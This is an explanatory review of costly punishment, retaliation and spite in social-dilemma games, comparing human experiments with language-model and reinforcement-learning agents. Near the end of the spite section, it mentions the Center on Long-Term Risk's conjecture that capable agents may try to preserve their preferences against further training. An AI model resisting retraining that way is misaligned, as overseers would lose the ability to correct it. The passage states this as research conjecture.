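# Costly punishment and retaliation by language models and reinforcement-learning agents in social dilemmas

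## What costly punishment is and how experiments measure it in people

Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to lower someone else's. Examples include a striker dropping an old friend who crossed the picket line and a customer spending an afternoon on a complaint that will never get the money back. Economists and evolutionary biologists study this behavior because it is hard to explain by self-interest and may help explain how large groups of strangers manage to cooperate. Their experiments use small games played for real money, with rules simple enough that anyone can work out what a selfish player would do.

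AI researchers have since used these games to study language models and reinforcement-learning agents. Language models, which learn to continue text from a huge body of human writing, play the games through written instructions. Reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and reward, play them repeatedly until their behaviour settles. Researchers compare the behaviour of both with the human results.

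Experiments usually study costly punishment in a social dilemma, where each agent gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter, 2008) gives tax paying, teamwork, recycling and climate policy as examples. A free rider is an agent that benefits from a shared good without contributing to it.

Punishment can be classified by who imposes it. Direct punishment comes from the victim of a wrong, and third-party punishment comes from an observer whom the wrong did not affect. In peer punishment, members of a group punish one another without a central authority. This overlaps with direct punishment, since a group member who fines a free rider has usually lost money because of the free riding. The motive can't be inferred from the type of punishment, because people can impose the same fine to deter, out of a sense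 of fairness, or out of a grudge or spite.

### The games

Werner Güth and colleagues introduced the ultimatum game in 1982. One player, the proposer, suggests one division of a fixed sum, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. Both players get their shares if the responder accepts and nothing if the responder rejects, so a rejection directly punishes the proposer and costs the responder the amount offered. Rejecting 20 out of 100 costs the responder 20 and the proposer 80. The punishment ratio, meaning how much the target loses for each unit the punisher pays, is then 4 to 1. The ratio is higher for lower offers. It is 3 to 1 for an offer of 25 and 1 to 1 for an even split.

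*The nature of human altruism*, a 2003 review by Fehr and Fischbacher, describes a version of the third-party punishment game in which an allocator starts with 100 units, a recipient with nothing and a third party with 50. The allocator can give the recipient any amount, and this choice does not affect the third party's money. The third party sees the transfer and can then spend some of the 50 units to reduce the allocator's holdings by three units for each unit spent.

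The public goods game puts a whole group in a social dilemma. Each of n players receives y tokens and decides how many to put in a common pot. Every token in the pot pays a return, a, to every player, whether or not that player contributed. If player i contributes g_i tokens, the payoff is

payoff of i = y − g_i + a × (total contributions of all n players)

The return a is below 1, so a player loses money on each token they contribute. But n times a is above 1, so each contribution raises the group's total earnings. Some researchers describe the same game as multiplying the pot and sharing it equally. With four players, a multiplier of 1.6 gives each player a return of 0.4 per token. In the version with punishment, players then see what the others contributed and can pay to reduce one another's earnings.

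### One round, worked through

In the game that Herrmann and colleagues used, four players hold 20 tokens each, and every token put in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. A player who contributes a token therefore loses 0.6 tokens on balance, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. In the punishment stage, each player can assign up to ten deduction points to each of the others. Each point costs the punisher one token and the target three.

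If everyone contributes everything, the pot holds 80 and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and one keeps everything, the pot holds 60 and pays 24 to each player. The contributors end with 24, while the free rider ends with 44, his own 20 plus the same 24. That is 12 more than he would have earned by contributing. He gains this 12 whatever the others do, because he gains 0.6 for each of the 20 tokens he keeps instead of contributing.

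| Situation | Free rider | Contributor who punishes | Each of the other two | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | – | – | – | 128 (32 each) |
| One free rides, no punishment | 44 | 24 | 24 | 116 |
| One contributor assigns four points | 32 | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| One contributor assigns five points | 29 | 19 | 24 | 96 |
| Nobody contributes | – | – | – | 80 (20 each) |

Four punishment points reduce the free rider's earnings to 32, the same as he would have earned by contributing, so a selfish player who expects four points is indifferent between contributing and free riding. Points come only in whole numbers, so deterring him takes five. Fewer points are enough for a smaller offence. One point cancels the gain from holding back five tokens, and any more than that turns the gain into a loss.

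The table also shows what punishment costs. A contributor who pays for all five points alone ends the round with 19 tokens, one fewer than if nobody had contributed anything, and the group as a whole loses 20 tokens. Punishment can only pay for itself in later rounds. If the free rider contributes from the next round on, every contributor's earnings rise from 24 to 32 tokens a round. The punisher then gains eight tokens a round for a single payment of five, which looks like a good deal when many rounds remain, but the other two contributors gain the same eight tokens without paying anything.

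This is second-order free riding, in which people cooperate but leave the cost of punishment to others. Punishment then becomes a second public good that people are tempted not to contribute to. The punishment ratio matters a great deal because at 1 to 1, the free rider would have to receive 13 points, and the eight tokens gained from one round of reformed behavior would no longer cover the cost.

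In a one-shot game, punishers pay to punish someone they will never meet again, so a player who cares only about their own earnings will not punish. For the same reason, a selfish responder will accept any offer above zero, and a selfish third party will keep all 50 units. In the public goods game, a selfish player who expects the others to be selfish too will expect no punishment and so contribute nothing, just as if there were no punishment stage.

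Repeating the game does not by itself sustain cooperation if everyone knows which round is the last. In a ten-round game, nobody contributes or punishes in round ten, so nothing done in round nine can influence round ten, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Economists call this backward induction. It assumes that every player is selfish and rational and knows that the others are too, but people in laboratory experiments do not behave that way.

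### What people do

Fehr and Fischbacher's review reports the robust finding that responders in the ultimatum game reject offers below 25 percent of the sum to be divided with very high probability. Most who reject give unfairness as their reason. Proposers seem to anticipate these rejections, since an even split is often the most common offer. In the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, the average gift is much lower, so a good part of the generosity in ultimatum offers is a response to the threat of rejection.

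Fehr and Fischbacher also tested how much of this rejection is strategic. Responders played ten games, each with a new proposer and 10 units to divide, and stated the smallest amount they would accept. The average was about 3 units when nobody could see their past decisions. It rose to more than 4 when proposers could see them, and 82 percent of responders raised their threshold. People understand that a tough reputation earns them more, but the 3-unit threshold shows that they also reject low offers when they cannot build one.

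Some third parties also punish. In the game with 100 and 50 units, 55 percent of third parties punished allocators who gave less than half, and they spent more on punishment when the allocator gave less. Between 70 and 80 percent of recipients expected unfair allocators to be punished.

The standard result for public goods comes from Fehr and Gächter's (2000) *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. In Zurich, 112 students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in groups of four with the same 20 tokens and return of 0.4. "Partners" stayed in one group throughout, while "strangers" changed groups at random every round. Participants earned 41 Swiss francs on average, about $32 at the time.

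| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Among partners, 82.5 percent contributed everything they had in the last round with punishment, and 53 percent contributed nothing in the last round without it. Contributions jumped when punishment began and dropped when it ended, and the order in which the groups played the two conditions made little difference.

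The strangers' behaviour is the most important evidence about motive. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in the working-paper version of *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, call an interaction one-shot if a person has no future dealings with the same group members, even if the person plays again with others. Strangers had a chance of less than 0.05 percent of meeting the same three people in the next round, and behaviour was much the same in extra sessions where this chance was zero. Among partners, too, the experimenters shuffled the order in which contributions appeared, so that nobody could follow one person's record from round to round. Elinor Ostrom and colleagues had tested costly punishment in 1992 without such precautions. Their participants could build reputations over an unknown number of rounds, so a selfish player might have had reason to punish.

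Players mostly punished low contributors, and the further someone's contribution fell below the others' average, the more punishment points they received. Among partners, 89 percent of sanctions against players who had held something back led to a higher contribution in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average. For strangers, the figures were 78 percent and 3.8 tokens. Early on, the cost of punishing outweighed the gain from cooperation, so groups with punishment earned less than groups without it. Partners earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round on, and strangers did so only in the last two rounds.

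These numbers are hard to compare with later work because the 2000 experiment had no fixed punishment ratio. Each point took 10 percent of the target's earnings for the round, and the price rose from 1 token for a single point to 30 tokens for ten. Against the lone free rider with 44 tokens, a punisher's first point would have cost 1 token and removed 4.4, while ten points from one punisher would have cost 30 tokens and removed all 44. Three contributors could have removed his whole advantage by giving one point each, at a cost of 1 token apiece.

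In a 2002 experiment that became the model for most later studies, Fehr and Gächter used a simpler ratio of 3 to 1. No two players met more than once, so any benefit from reforming a free rider went to other people. Even so, contributions rose quickly once punishment was available, and fell without it. Fehr and Gächter called such punishment altruistic. The term refers to the effect on others rather than to a kind motive, since they traced the behaviour to anger at free riders.

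Özgür Gürerk and colleagues let participants choose in every round between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Many chose the group without sanctions at first and switched later. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game for language models and used the human figures as their benchmark: an average contribution of 18.3 out of 20, with 92.9 percent of participants in the sanctioning group by the final rounds. People there also punished more than they rewarded, by a ratio of 1.66 to 1.

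Herrmann and colleagues showed that punishment works better in some places than in others. They recruited 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. The students played the game from the worked example in fixed groups, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The researchers chose students of similar age and background so that differences between cities would not reflect differences in who took part.

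Average contributions ranged from 4.9 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen without punishment, and much more widely with it, from 5.7 in Athens to 18.0 in Boston. The average rose from 4.9 to 14.1 tokens in Melbourne but fell from 6.4 to 5.7 in Athens. The option to punish raised contributions by a statistically significant amount in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

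Cities differed only a little in how harshly people punished free riders, but they differed more in antisocial punishment, which is the punishment of people who contributed as much as the punisher or more. Some cities had hardly any, while in others people punished generous players as hard as free riders. Groups contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90 across the 16 cities. The correlation cannot establish the cause, but a plausible mechanism is that punishing players gives them little reason to contribute more if contributing does not protect them from punishment.

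The definition of antisocial punishment compares the target's contribution with the punisher's, not with the group's. A player who contributed 5 tokens and fines another who also contributed 5 is punishing antisocially, even if both were free riding on the rest. Some of these fines may have been attempts to raise contributions, but revenge is the more likely explanation for much of the rest. Across the whole sample, people who received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next. They never learned who had fined them, so this counter-punishment (retaliation for being punished) relied on guessing, and high contributors were the best guess. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law and in those where people more readily excuse tax evasion and fare dodging.

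This variation makes it hard to judge whether a machine punishes "like a human". Most of the earlier experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe, where antisocial punishment is rare. A language model that fined only free riders would resemble participants in Boston but not those in Athens.

### How software plays the same games

To have a language model play, a researcher writes a prompt, the text the model receives as input, that contains the rules, the history of the game so far and a request for a decision. An ordinary program extracts the move from the model's reply (a number of tokens, an acceptance, a list of deduction points), calculates everyone's payoffs and adds them to the prompt for the next round. The model itself does not change during the game, so the prompt is its only source of information about earlier rounds. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used this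 method to run groups of seven agents for 15 rounds. Each agent received the rules, its own decisions and reasoning from the previous five rounds, and anonymous figures on the other agents, and had to justify each decision. The prompts did not suggest what an agent should aim for. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and three reasoning models, o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

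Small choices in an experiment's set-up can change what its results mean. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, bargain over $10 in an ultimatum game. The prompt told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless, so a greedy agent's rejections reflect the instruction at least as much as the model. The game also allowed up to five rounds of offers, and a rejection is certain to cost the responder money only in the last round. Rejecting an offer in the first round is a bargaining move, because the responder gives up nothing yet and may get a better offer.

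Group size also affects how much punishment it takes to deter free riding. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues multiplied the pot by 1.6, as if for four players, but divided it among however many agents had joined. When all seven joined, each token contributed returned only about 0.23 tokens to each agent. An agent that contributed nothing therefore gained about 15 tokens, compared with 12 in a group of four, and deterring it took six punishment points instead of five.

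*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) addresses another weakness in the comparison with people. Teo ran Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes through the game of Herrmann and colleagues, with 24 groups of four to match the human sample from St. Gallen. Unlike the 96 students in that sample, 96 copies of one model differ only through chance in how the program samples each word. The experimenter sets the amount of chance with a parameter called temperature, which Teo varied from 0.2 to 1.3. Teo also varied whether the prompt had a neutral, cooperative or competitive tone. An average over such copies describes one model under one set of conditions, and it can match a human average without matching the variation among people. Language models also aren't paid, so their "cost" of punishing is a number in a prompt, whereas the students in Zurich took home less cash. None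 of the models in these three studies is newer than early 2025, so it is safer to apply the studies' set-ups to current systems than their results.

A reinforcement-learning agent usually starts with no written rules and no human examples. At each step it observes its surroundings, and its policy, typically a neural network, assigns a probability to every available move. The agent makes a move and receives a numerical reward from the environment. The learning algorithm periodically updates the policy so that moves that led to more total reward than expected become more likely and those that led to less become rarer. This repeats over thousands or millions of games. Many experiments use a sequential social dilemma, which takes place in a simulated world where cooperating requires a course of behaviour over many moves instead of a single choice. Punishing is an additional move that reduces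 the agent's own reward and reduces its target's by more. Because reward shapes the agent's behaviour, an agent that loses too much by punishing early in training may stop trying it long before any benefit from better-behaved neighbours could appear. The neighbours are also learning, so that benefit keeps changing. Researchers therefore train the agents several times from different random starting points, compare how often they punish, and compare how well the group does with and without the option to punish.

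## How to tell deterrence, fairness, retaliation and spite apart

An agent's reason for punishing helps predict how it will behave in other situations. An agent that punishes to improve others' behaviour has no reason to continue once nobody can learn from the punishment. A spiteful agent still has a reason to continue, and it may also punish partners who have cooperated.

### Five explanations of one act

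Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game rejects an offer of 20 out of 100. The motive may be deterrence, which means punishing or threatening to punish in order to change what others do later. In that case, the responder gives up 20 now in the hope of better offers. The motive may instead be aversion to being worse off than others. Such a responder would rather both players had nothing than have 20 while the proposer has 80. This aversion is the part of fairness that leads to punishment, and it depends only on the final amounts.

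Retaliation means harming an agent because it harmed you, so it depends on what the proposer did. A retaliating responder would reject a mean offer of 20 from the proposer but accept the same 20 if a lottery had set it. Spite is a preference for others doing worse, held for its own sake, so a spiteful responder gives up the 20 in order to make the proposer lose 80.

A language model may reject a low offer without any of these motives. Its training text includes many descriptions of the ultimatum game, in which people often reject low offers. The model may answer "reject" because such text tends to continue that way, whatever the payoffs in the prompt.

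*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines spite more broadly, as a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions. "Terminal" means that the agent wants this for its own sake. The definition covers vengefulness and a wish to harm members of a particular group, but not punishing norm violations as a means to another goal. Retaliation is still worth distinguishing from unconditional spite, because an unconditionally spiteful agent also harms cooperators, whom a vengeful agent leaves alone.

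### Why one rejection cannot settle it

For a two-player game, Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, write a player's utility as

U = own payoff − a × (amount by which the player is behind) − b × (amount by which the player is ahead)

The weight b is at least 0, below 1 and never larger than a, since people generally mind being behind more than being ahead. Suppose the proposer offers a share x, below one half, of a pie of size 1. Accepting leaves the responder behind by 1 − 2x, with a utility of x − a(1 − 2x). Rejecting leaves both players with nothing and a utility of 0. The responder therefore rejects when

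x < a / (1 + 2a)

A spiteful responder's utility is own payoff − s × other player's payoff. This is the simplest version of the model that Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, starts from, where altruists put a positive weight on the other's money and spiteful people a negative one. Accepting is worth x − s(1 − x), so the spiteful responder rejects when

x < s / (1 + s)

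The first formula with a = 1 and the second with s = 0.5 both give a threshold of one third, so both responders reject an offer of 30 out of 100 and accept 35.

Testing more offers would not help distinguish a Fehr–Schmidt responder from a spiteful one. When a player is behind, the Fehr–Schmidt utility equals (1 + a) × own payoff − a × other's payoff. Dividing this by 1 + a gives the spiteful utility with spite weight s = a/(1 + a). So for every value of a, a spiteful responder with this weight makes the same choice as the Fehr–Schmidt responder at every offer below one half, and both accept every offer of one half or more.

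The other explanations fit these rejections too. A selfish responder would reject the same offers if a rejection is likely to bring in an extra third of a pie over later rounds. A responder who takes any offer below a third as an insult would also reject them, as would a language model that has learned a rule of thumb to reject such offers.

This is a problem for studies that infer a model's preferences from its acceptance threshold. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had Gemma-7B, a small open-weight model, play ultimatum games over pots of 2 to 10 units. They repeated each setup 100 times and estimated a = 0.454 from the lowest offer the model usually accepted. A spite weight of 0.31 would fit the same threshold.

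The data may not show any aversion, because Gemma-7B accepted practically every positive offer, as a selfish responder would. Offers came in whole units, and a responder who accepts 1 unit out of 10 has an aversion parameter a of at most 0.125, and it could be zero. Corazzini and colleagues did not test a larger or newer model in this game.

### A case that separates spite from inequity aversion

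The two utilities differ when the target is not ahead. Suppose two players have both cooperated and earned the same, and one can pay 1 to take 3 from the other. A spiteful player with s = 0.5 would lose 1 but value the other's loss at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, for a net gain of 0.5. An inequity-averse player would lose 1 and also dislike being ahead by 2, so their utility would change by −1 − 2b, which is a loss whatever the value of a.

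Against someone far ahead, both players punish. The spiteful one gains 0.5 again, and the inequity-averse one with a = 1 gains 1, because the gap shrinks by 2. In general, a spiteful player punishes anyone if the punishment ratio is above 1/s. An inequity-averse player punishes only someone who is ahead, and only if the ratio is above (1 + a)/a. In Fehr and Schmidt's example, a player with a = 4 would pay one dollar to take $1.25 from someone richer.

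In larger groups, Fehr and Schmidt average the comparisons over all the other players. In the earlier example of a lone free rider in a group of four, a contributor who buys a deduction point closes her gap to the free rider by 2 tokens but falls 1 token behind each of the other two contributors. These effects cancel out, leaving only the cost of the point, so she will not punish alone however large her a is. If the other two each buy a point, she prefers to join them when a + b is above 1.5. A spiteful contributor with s = 0.5 gains 0.5 from every point she buys, whoever receives it. A lone punisher in such a group is therefore evidence against inequity aversion, at least if she compares herself with everyone.

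Antisocial punishment, such as fining an equally cooperative partner, may indicate spite, but it may also be revenge for an earlier fine. Two measurements help distinguish these motives, and Teo reports both for the Qwen models. The first is whom a model punishes in the first round, when nobody has yet been punished. The second is the correlation between the punishment a player receives in one round and the punishment it sends in the next.

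### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what should happen when an experimenter changes the game. The entries for spite assume that s is below 1, and those for the script assume that the wording of the game stays familiar.

| Change to the game | Deterrence | Aversion to being worse off | Retaliation | Spite | Familiar script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot anonymous play | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
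| Known last round | Stops in that round | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Punishing costs more per unit removed | Stops when the cost exceeds the future gain | Stops when the ratio falls below (1 + a)/a | Becomes rarer | Stops when the ratio falls below 1/s | No change |
| A lottery makes the low offer | Accepts | Rejects as before | Accepts | Rejects as before | Rejects as before |
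| Rejection takes the same amount from both players | Rejects only if it improves later offers | Accepts | Rejects if angry enough | Accepts | Rejects as before |
| Rejection leaves the proposer's share intact | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects as before |
| Target cooperated and earned the same | Does not punish | Does not punish | Does not punish | Punishes if the ratio is above 1/s | Probably does not punish |

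Punishing in a one-shot game or a known last round can't bring the future gains that deterrence needs. People still punish in these settings, as did the strangers studied by Fehr and Gächter and the anonymous responders studied by Fehr and Fischbacher. Inexperience probably doesn't explain this. Levine used only the tenth and last round of ultimatum games in four countries, where players faced a new opponent each round. After nine rounds of practice, responders still rejected many offers.

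Asking punishers for their reasons is less reliable. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, who report that people cite deterrence when they have to justify revenge. But when people decide how severe a punishment should be, they focus more on whether it matches the offence than on whether it will prevent another. The justifications language models write alongside their moves deserve at least as much caution.

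Varying the cost of punishment is a good way to detect a script. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), human third parties punished less often as the cost rose, while DeepSeek-v3 punished unfair divisions at a high rate largely regardless of cost. A script would explain this, but so would a strong preference if none of the costs was high enough to outweigh it. DeepSeek-v3 dates from late 2024, and its successors may behave differently.

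The exact cut-offs in the table also depend on utilities being linear. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) studied people under widely varied payoffs to separate altruism, spite and inequity aversion. It found that people react more than proportionally to large inequalities. It also found more antisocial people than earlier studies had. Some lowered their own payoff with no strategic return, which neither inequity aversion nor spite explains.

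### Lotteries and intentions

Fehr and Schmidt's later survey, *Experimental Evidence and New Theories*, covers the main human tests of whether intentions matter. Sally Blount ran the first in 1995, comparing ordinary ultimatum offers with offers drawn at random by a computer or chosen by a neutral third party. Responders accepted lower offers from the random draw, as retaliation predicts, but not from the third party, which retaliation can't explain. Her design had weaknesses, since participants in two of the three conditions made decisions in both roles before learning which one counted, and in another she misled them about whether there were any proposers.

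Later experiments avoided these problems. Offerman found in 1999 that people were 67 percent more likely to reduce an opponent's payoff when the opponent had chosen the low offer than when a computer had. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher used a game in which player A could give money to player B or take up to 6 units away, and B could then pay to reduce A's income by 3 units for each unit spent. B spent more on reducing A's income when A had made the choice than when a random device had. In both experiments, some people also punished after a random draw, so retaliation does not explain all of the punishment.

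Another test keeps the human proposer but changes what else the proposer could have offered. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher let proposers choose between keeping 8 out of 10 and one other division. When the alternative was an even split, 45 percent of responders rejected the 8–2 offer, but only 9 percent did when the alternative was for the proposer to keep all 10. Accepting or rejecting the 8–2 offer led to the same payoffs in both cases, so neither inequity aversion nor a fixed spite weight can explain the difference.

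Retaliation can explain why responders reject offers in the ultimatum game, but so can a form of deterrence. Aleksanyan, Allahverdyan and Bardakhchyan (2023), in *Ultimatum game*, treat rejection as a rational attempt to force better offers in the long run. In their theory, a responder never rejects the best available offer, because no better one can be forced. They propose a test with players of unequal wealth. Their theory predicts that a rich responder will reject more offers from a poor proposer, because he can afford to lose more. If fairness were the motive, they expect he would demand less. In their model, a responder twice as rich as the proposer can hold out for up to two thirds of the sum.

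A fixed spite weight has another problem. Levine used rejection rates to estimate how many people are spiteful and how strongly, and then calculated what proposers from the same population should demand. The answer was much more than real proposers ask for. He therefore let the weight on the other's payoff depend on the other's character:

weight = (own coefficient + λ × opponent's coefficient) / (1 + λ)

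In Levine's model, altruists have positive coefficients, spiteful people have negative ones, and λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a mild altruist with a coefficient of 0.2 who faces an opponent at −0.8 puts a weight of about −0.13 on the opponent's payoff and acts spitefully. In the ultimatum game, a low offer suggests that the proposer is spiteful, so the model predicts behavior much like retaliation.

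In *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, Rotemberg instead supposes that people become angry when someone shows less than a minimal level of altruism. He argues that this fits the experiments with more plausible parameter values than the models of Levine or of Fehr and Schmidt.

### Changing what a rejection does

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher also tested a game in which rejecting an 8–2 offer took 2 units from each player, leaving them with 6 and 0. Rejection left the gap at 6, so an inequity-averse responder should never reject, yet 19 percent did, compared with 56 percent in the usual game. Fehr and Schmidt's survey concludes from these two rates that about a third of the rejections in the usual game fit a pure taste for punishing unfair intentions or unfair people.

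That third is better read as a minimum. The alteration also lowered the punishment ratio from 4:1 to 1:1, since a responder who gave up 2 units now took only 2 from the proposer instead of 8. Some people who wanted revenge may have decided that it was no longer worth losing 2 units. A responder with a spite weight below 1 would also have accepted, because losing 2 units outweighs the pleasure of seeing the proposer lose 2.

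In Bolton and Zwick's 1995 impunity game, the responder can still refuse, but refusing removes only the responder's share, and the proposer keeps the rest. A responder who refuses 2 out of 10 loses 2 units without hurting the proposer, so refusing satisfies neither spite nor a wish to retaliate. It also widens the gap between them from 6 to 8, which an inequity-averse responder would want to avoid. A language model's refusal in this game is therefore good evidence that it is following a script, especially if it refuses as often as in the ordinary ultimatum game. Human proposers understood the change, and the vast majority made very unfair offers.

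A person might still refuse out of pride, and a model that imitates people might reproduce that refusal. An experimenter can test for this by presenting the same payoffs in an unfamiliar story, without the words "proposer" and "offer". If the refusals disappear, the wording was probably producing them. Teo applied the same idea to the public goods game by giving one costly sanction four different names.

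### Third parties

A third party who lost nothing has no personal injury to avenge. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) makes a related distinction between anger at being shortchanged, which victims act on themselves, and norms, which depend on third parties to enforce them. But it groups inequity aversion, tit-for-tat retaliation and revenge together as ways of keeping a relationship in balance. Predicting punishment requires separating them, because a lottery can produce inequality without giving anyone a reason for revenge.

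The usual third-party game does not fully isolate norm enforcement either. A third party who watches the allocator keep all 100 units has 50 units less than the allocator. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula for three players, spending 1 unit to take 3 from the allocator changes the third party's utility by −1 + a + b/2. With a = 1, this is positive for any b above zero. Aversion to being worse off could therefore produce much of the punishment. Giving the third party as much money as the allocator would remove this explanation.

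### A deterrent habit that outlasts its use

The hardest case is an agent that learned to punish because fining its training partners changed their behaviour to its benefit. If researchers then put the agent in a one-shot game with a stranger and it punishes again, it can't be deterring the stranger, although it has the habit because deterrence worked in training.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks human vengefulness likely originated as deterrence, and suggests that it may have generalised badly to situations where revenge protects nobody. This vengefulness counts as spite under the Center's definition because the person now wants the wrongdoer to suffer, whatever purpose the desire once served. The same could happen in machine training if wanting to punish is simpler to learn than calculating when punishment is beneficial.

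An agent can punish in a one-shot game without wanting anyone to suffer. It may have misunderstood the instructions and expect to meet the other player again. It may also be applying a rule, such as "fine whoever contributes least", without valuing the other player's loss.

Researchers can also vary the chance of another round from zero to near certainty. An agent that calculates deterrence should punish more as the chance rises, while one with a fixed habit should punish at much the same rate throughout. Another test is to add an option that takes less of the agent's own payoff than the fine does and prevents the next offence without lowering the offender's payoff. An agent that punishes only to prevent offences should switch to this option, while one that punishes for revenge should keep choosing the fine. Neither test is conclusive for a learned rule, since an agent may ignore an option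 that it never encountered in training.

Further training may also help distinguish a habit of punishing from a terminal preference for it. Punishment in one-shot games lowers the punisher's reward and brings no later gain, so more training on such games should weaken a habit. A terminal preference might last longer, since the Center expects agents to try to preserve their preferences. That is a conjecture about more capable systems, and it would not apply to a simple reinforcement-learning agent that cannot influence its own training.

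Even one-shot punishment can deter if the other player knows the punisher's disposition in advance. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a proposer with b below 0.5 who knows the responder's a offers a/(1 + 2a). A responder with a = 1 receives a third of the pie, while a selfish responder receives nothing. The responder gains from being willing to reject even though it never rejects an offer, which is one way training could favour spite. To rule out this kind of deterrence, experimenters have to hide the responder's disposition from the proposer. This is difficult when both players are copies of the same language model, because the proposer may be able to predict the responder's decision by considering what it would do in the same position.

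## Do language models reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game?

Some language models reject low offers much as people do, others accept everything, and a few reject nearly everything, even offers that nobody would call unfair. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) repeats the common summary that models share people's concern for fairness and reject low offers unless a prompt tells them to maximise their own earnings. This holds for some models under some prompts. But few experiments can distinguish a concern for fairness from a remembered result, and in the most thorough attempt to do so, most of the twelve models did not adjust properly when the payoffs changed.

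### Simulated people

An early test had language models simulate people instead of playing for themselves. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, wrote short scenarios in which, for example, Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4. Each scenario stopped just before her decision, and they recorded the probabilities the model gave to "accept" and "reject" as the next word. They tested five of OpenAI's models on every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10, with 10,000 pairs of names.

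The largest of the five, text-davinci-002, closely matched human behaviour. It almost always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1. The smaller models accepted low offers about as often as generous ones.

The players' names also affected acceptance. The average probability of acceptance was 20 percent when a man offered a woman $2 and 60 percent when a woman offered a man $2. Human experiments also report gender differences, but not consistently. A gap this large suggests that text-davinci-002 was continuing a story about a man and a woman. Its acceptance curve is evidence of what it had learned about people, but only weak evidence of how it would play as itself.

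Aher and colleagues acknowledged that the models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of these experiments. They wrote new material for the three other experiments in their paper but not for the ultimatum game, so text-davinci-002 may have matched the human curve because its training data described that curve. They did not run the game on GPT-4, and text-davinci-002 is now several generations old.

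### The same offers under two sets of payoffs

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, built a test that can detect when a model is repeating the human result. The test is one of five experimental environments, which also include a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game with punishment. For each environment, he took a benchmark from published human experiments, varied the presentation and instructions, and finally changed the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour was no longer advantageous.

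He ran twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a single consumer graphics card. The largest was Qwen3-32B, with 32 billion parameters. Only one, R1-Distill, was a reasoning model. It is a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's much larger R1.

In the ordinary game over 100 points, a selfish responder accepts every offer. In the altered version, rejecting an offer gives the responder 40 points, so a selfish responder should reject every offer below 40 and accept every offer above it. A model that repeats the human result would still reject only offers below about a third of the total. The two would therefore respond differently only to offers between 30 and 40.

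At first each model played against a copy of itself, and seven of the nine never made an offer in that range as proposer. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every responder the same nine offers: 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50. Each responder faced each offer in twenty games under each set of payoffs.

Only R1-Distill set its acceptance threshold where the altered payoffs required. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95 percent of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Its choices agreed with the payoffs 98 percent of the time, compared with a median of 61 percent across the models. Six of the others behaved as follows:

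| Model | Threshold when rejection pays nothing | Threshold when rejection pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | None, accepts everything | None, accepts everything |

Qwen3-32B is the clearest case of a model using a remembered rejection threshold. It had no threshold in the ordinary game. When rejecting an offer earned it 40 points, it rejected offers of 10 to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so it got 7 and 3 fewer points than it would have by rejecting them. Its new threshold was close to the human one and lower than the threshold that would have earned it the most points.

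Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40. Phi3-mini and Llama3.1-8B rejected offers too rarely and too irregularly in the altered game to have a threshold. By contrast, Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma2-9B rejected almost every offer in the ordinary game, where accepting always earns points.

A concern for fairness cannot explain why a responder rejects an even split, since neither player is ahead. Spite could explain it only if the responder cared more about the proposer's loss than about its own gain. More likely, these two models did not follow the logic of the game. Gemma2-9B's proposals also suggest this, because it offered 22 points on average, an amount it would almost always have refused as a responder.

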